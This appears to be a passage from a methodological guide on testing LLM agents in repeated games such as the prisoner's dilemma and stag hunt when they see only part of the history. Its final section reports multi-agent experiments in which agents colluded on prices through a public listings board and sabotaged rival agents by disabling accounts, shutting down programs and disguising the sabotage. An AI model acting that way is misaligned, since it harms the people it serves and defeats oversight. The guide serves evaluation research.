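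An evaluator who tested the agent against only the first partner would describe a very generous version of tit-for-tat, and one who tested it against only the second would describe a strict version. Both would be wrong, because the agent never chooses at random. An agent that forgave at random would forgive both partners at the same rate, so comparing the two rates reveals the mistake. A gap of 50 percentage points is easy to see after about 20 defections by each partner.

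The gap is smaller if the evaluator also accounts for the agent's own last action. When the agent has just cooperated and its partner has just defected, tit-for-two-tats cooperates next with probability 1/(1 + p), where p is the partner's defection rate. This probability is 77% against the first partner and 56% against the second. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 100 such rounds with each partner, or roughly 350 rounds of play. A more detailed analysis can therefore make this error harder to notice.

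Distortion arises when an agent sees more than the evaluator's analysis assumes, or when the evaluator uses a one-round result to predict what an agent will do when it sees more rounds. For example, Llama 3.3 looked like generous tit-for-tat when one round was visible, but much more like tit-for-two-tats when two were visible.

If the games were recorded, a quicker check is to sort the agent's responses by what happened two rounds earlier. Tit-for-two-tats cooperates after an isolated defection but defects after two in a row, while a memory-1 agent responds the same way in both cases. This check only detects dependence on the round the evaluator chose. Testing against new opponents can also expose reactions to older events that the evaluator didn't think of.

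Varying only how often a random partner defects isn't always enough to reveal a distortion. This test can fail for win-stay lose-shift, which *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) gives as an example of a memory-1 strategy that isn't reactive. If an evaluator looks only at the partner's last action, and the partner sometimes defects at random, the strategy will seem to cooperate half the time after either action, whatever the partner's defection rate, so it will be indistinguishable from a strategy that chooses by coin toss.

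Win-stay lose-shift and a coin-tosser behave differently with a partner that repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects twice. If win-stay lose-shift opens with cooperation, it cooperates after all of the partner's cooperations and half of the partner's defections. A coin-tosser would cooperate half the time after either move.

This partner needs to remember its own last two actions, so it is outside the memory-1 set. Opponents inside the set are less revealing, because Press and Dyson's memory-1 substitute would look the same to them as the agent does. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) adds that the substitute's probabilities are averages over outcomes that nobody knows before the game. A memory-1 strategy fitted to recorded games therefore describes how the agent played against the opponent in those games, and may not predict how it will play against a different one.

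The order of an opponent's defections can matter as much as their number. An opponent that acts at random, one that repeats two cooperations and two defections, and one that alternates between the two actions can all defect half the time. But an evaluator who looks only at the opponent's last action will see tit-for-two-tats forgive 50% of defections by the first two and 100% of those by the third. A good set of opponents should include all three. It should also include one that usually cooperates but occasionally makes mistakes, because Glynatsi and colleagues note that longer memory seems especially relevant in noisy games.

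An evaluation should include opponents other than copies of the agent. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that a player with a longer memory can recognise a copy of itself from a sequence of moves that an averaged short-memory strategy would not produce. The player can then treat copies differently from other opponents, and self-play alone would not show how it treats those opponents.

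### When a short view acts as a hint

An agent that sees one past round without explanation may assume the encounter is a one-off. It then has good reason to defect, and the evaluator would record that defection as part of the agent's strategy for a repeated game.

The agent may also have to guess what its partner can see. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), both players could see the full history. The prompt lists every past round and states that players may adapt their strategies, but the agent isn't told that the other player can see the history too, or when the game will end. Beliefs about what others can see can affect behaviour, as when reasoning models cooperated more after reading that their choices would be public.

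To test for this, an evaluator can run the same situations with four versions of the prompt:

- The history alone, with no explanation
- A statement that the game has many rounds and that the agent will see only the previous one
- The same statement, plus a sentence saying that the other player also sees only the previous round
- The same statement, plus a sentence saying that the other player sees every round

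When both players' last actions are visible, this takes 1,000 calls at 50 per situation. Chance could then account for differences of up to about 20 percentage points in any one situation. With 400 calls per situation, that margin falls to about seven points.

If the agent chooses differently in the explained and unexplained versions, it was probably guessing about the game when it had no explanation. Comparing the unexplained version with one that says the game is played only once can show what it guessed. If the agent makes the same choices in those two versions but different ones in the explained version, it probably took the short history to mean a single encounter.

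A difference between the last two versions isn't necessarily a distortion. A partner that sees every round can keep retaliating for a move much longer than one that sees only the last round, so it makes sense for an agent to treat them differently. The evaluator should use the version that matches the setting the test is meant to represent.

Adding an explanation also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the history. A control with an equally long but irrelevant sentence, such as one about formatting, would show whether this affects the result. For long windows, a similar control is to replace the old rounds while keeping the length constant.

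Asking an agent how long it expects the game to last is easy and can reveal obvious misunderstandings, but the answer isn't always a good guide to the agent's choices. In four of five tasks, Sobotka and colleagues could estimate hidden facts about a game more accurately from a model's internal activity than from the model's answers about them.

### When the agent already knows the game

The prisoner's dilemma is common in language models' training data, so models may repeat a familiar answer instead of responding to the payoffs they are given. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, March 2026) checked for this by changing the game's payoffs and labels. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, all of which are now much weaker than the strongest models.

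Each game lasted 16 rounds, and agents saw the full history. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 4 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If one player defected against a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned 1. The researchers then replaced the payoffs with those of a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation now earned each player 6, and defecting against a cooperator earned 4, so an agent that expected cooperation had no reason to defect. In other versions, they used the stag hunt's action labels with either set of payoffs.

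The table gives average points per game when each model played itself, calculated from the paper's results for nine combinations of three prompting styles. If both players always cooperate, each earns 64 points with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 96 with the stag hunt payoffs. If both always defect, each earns 32 with either set of payoffs. The table corrects for two captions in the paper that appear to be swapped. In the results captioned as using new labels alone, both players score 96, which isn't possible with the original payoffs.

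| Model | Dilemma payoffs, dilemma labels | Dilemma payoffs, stag hunt labels | Stag hunt payoffs, dilemma labels | Stag hunt payoffs, stag hunt labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | 37 | 35 | 72 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |

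Mistral Large shows the clearest effect of labels. With each set of payoffs, it scored higher when the labels came from the same game as the payoffs. In the stag hunt, the labels changed its score by 20 points, although they didn't affect which choice was best. A test of Mistral with only one set of labels would partly have measured its response to those labels.

Georgousis and colleagues interpret the scores of 96 as evidence that the best-performing models adapted to the new incentives. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may have just kept cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking is better evidence of adaptation, because it mostly defected in the dilemma and cooperated much more often in the stag hunt.

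DeepSeek R1 mostly kept defecting after the payoffs changed. It may have been repeating the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma, or it may have been cautious, since an agent that cooperates alone in the stag hunt still earns only 1 point. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

One of the scripted opponents changed along with the payoffs because it was designed to play an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means always defecting. The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability one third. Against such an opponent, any strategy earns about 43 points on average, close to what the models scored. Georgousis and colleagues report that models took much longer to understand this opponent in the stag hunt, but no model could have learned to predict random choices. An evaluator who changes the payoffs should keep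 the scripted opponents the same.

The researchers also changed rock-paper-scissors by tripling the stakes when rock meets paper. This shifts the equilibrium from playing each action a third of the time to playing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models still played each action about a third of the time, which is a stronger sign of a memorised answer because that strategy was no longer correct.

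An evaluator should make one change that is not expected to affect behaviour and another that is. For example, multiplying every payoff by 7 and adding 3 turns Axelrod's textbook payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 into 24, 3, 38 and 10 without changing any incentive. Switching to stag hunt payoffs does change the incentives. The evaluator should run both versions at more than one window length. If a window effect appears with the textbook payoffs but disappears after rescaling, the effect may depend on the agent recognising the game.

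### When the agent doesn't use what it sees

If a longer window makes no difference, the agent may not need the extra rounds, or it may be failing to use them. The stag hunt results include an example of the second possibility, in which a scripted partner alternated between defecting and cooperating regardless of what the agent did. The agent could see every earlier round. Matching the partner in each round would have earned 64 points, always cooperating 56 and always defecting 48. Across the three basic prompting styles, the models' averages ranged from 44 to 54, so every model did worse than it would have by always cooperating.

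The same partner is much less informative in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is always the best choice against a partner that doesn't react, so an agent can get the maximum score without noticing the pattern.

In May 2026, Sobotka and colleagues studied this problem in more detail with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest games, the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The agents saw the full history but had to work them out. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probabilities from the language model's internal activity.

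Llama 3.1 achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games, and would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

A probe trained on a model's internal activity can predict the opponent's likely actions even if the model hasn't estimated them, because the probe can learn to do part of the calculation itself. Sobotka and colleagues tested for this by training a similar probe on the raw history. It predicted the opponent's action probabilities almost as well, since estimating them mostly requires counting past actions. It did poorly on harder questions, such as finding the equilibrium, so the models' internal activity contained more than a copy of the history.

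Evaluators who have no access to a model's internals can still count the opponent's past actions, calculate the best response and compare its payoff with what the agent earned. A large gap means the agent failed to use information in its prompt. This test only works against opponents that don't react to the agent's actions, because against a reactive opponent the best choice also depends on its effect on later rounds.

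Part of the gap came from the models' preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, they often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they chose B much less reliably when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers changed which action came first, so swapping the labels in half of the runs is a useful check here too.

By round 15, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. Cutting the history to its last ten rounds would remove the first round, which may have had an unusually strong influence. An evaluator could test this by keeping the first round in the prompt and removing one from the middle instead.

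Giving the agents more information didn't always help. In one comparison, agents chose the best response less often when the prompt described four possible opponent strategies than when it described two. The larger models did best when the prompt gave payoffs for the possible opponents but no strategies. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the amount of information may not have been the cause.

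Sobotka and colleagues required models to answer immediately with one letter in these games, and models that can reason first may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between information and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. A newer model that passes this check in a simple game may therefore still need testing in a more complicated one.

An evaluator can find out where an agent goes wrong by first asking it what the other player did in a particular round and how often that player defected overall. Wrong answers suggest that the agent has trouble reading the history. If the answers are right, the evaluator can then state the conclusion in the prompt, for example "the other player has defected in eight of the last ten rounds". If that changes the agent's choices, the agent had probably not drawn the conclusion on its own.

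If the conclusion makes no difference, the agent may be bad at choosing an action or have goals other than its own score. For example, an agent that cooperates with a persistent defector could be confused or generous. Running the check with an explicit instruction to maximise points helps separate these explanations.

### Whether the result holds in richer settings

A result can pass all of these tests and still apply only to games with two actions and a table of payoffs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents had much more freedom. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. The article doesn't give the payoffs, the number of agents or how often this happened, so the result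 is hard to compare with those of other tests.

Agents running the same model also behaved alike in a software project, where 18 of 30 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Results from self-play may therefore depend on a similarity that would be weaker between different models, or between copies of the same model with different instructions and experiences.

Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices in a market. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. An evaluator who restricts what agents can see has to check for other routes to the same information.

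In the most realistic experiment, three agents had conflicting instructions. Each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents from every model tested began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down competing programs. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

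The software conflict can show behaviour that a choice between C (cooperate) and D (defect) cannot, such as an agent disguising its sabotage as another agent's work, or apologising and proposing a truce. But it is much harder to tell why an agent in the software conflict behaved as it did. The agents discovered each other at different times and from different clues, so they were rarely in the same situation twice. An attack could be retaliation, a misunderstanding or a determined attempt to follow instructions. Even outcomes with the same label can differ in important ways, since some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

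Other experiments in the same article controlled more closely what each agent knew. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and together these pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Single agents that received all the facts were right almost every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to share or trust information rather than from an inability to judge it.

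This is a good model for tests of restricted observability. The agents talk freely about a realistic decision, but the evaluator still knows who saw what and which answer is correct. The single-agent version also provides a baseline for interpreting failure.

The Concordia contest, which ran at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested a wider range of social situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted agents. All of them ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the software around it, such as memory and planning. The agents had to cooperate in five kinds of text-based scenario:

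- Playing short games on a reality show
- Choosing a pub with friends
- Haggling over prices
- Deciding whether to join a strike
- Negotiating an alliance between villages

The final round used 14 new scenarios and unfamiliar partners. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in some scenarios and a minority in others. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly did better than the "rational agent" baseline. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so testing on new ones probably exposed solutions that worked only in familiar conditions.

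The low average is hard to interpret. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it seemed to require, and they later estimated how much each skill affected the scores. Persuasion and coordination, for example, were each associated with a drop of between 10 and 20 percentage points. But the paper lists eight skills for only five settings, and coordination appears only in the pub setting, so its estimated effect can't really be separated from the effects of that setting's other features. In a two-player game with a fixed history, an evaluator can change one such feature at a time.

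The Gradient Institute, an AI research organisation, recommends testing multi-agent systems in stages and combining simulations with observations of real use. For a restricted-observation test, the first stage might allow free conversation while keeping the same payoffs and history window. Later stages could add unfamiliar partners and then tools. Before each stage, the evaluator should use the earlier result to write down a prediction. If one model returned to cooperation sooner than another in the simple game, the evaluator might predict that it will also end a conflict over shared software sooner. If that prediction fails, the evaluator can look for the cause in whatever the latest stage added.

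### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to see which conclusions depend on the observation rule. A report should state:

- The exact prompt for every situation, including the action labels, their order and any instruction about goals. Model versions and settings such as temperature belong here too.
- The observation rule, including indirect sources of information such as scores, partner names and round numbers.
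- What the agents were told about the rule, including what they were told about their partners' view. If the prompt left this out, the report should say so.
- The strategies that the rule excluded, such as tit-for-two-tats when agents see only the last round.
- Results under at least two other observation rules, preferably one that shows less and one that shows more. Each result should come with the number of runs and how much they varied.
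- Whether the ranking of models changed between rules. If it did, the report should give each ranking separately instead of averaging them. It is also worth checking whether the scoring method affects the order, as Smith and colleagues did with several ranking methods, all of which produced the same top three.
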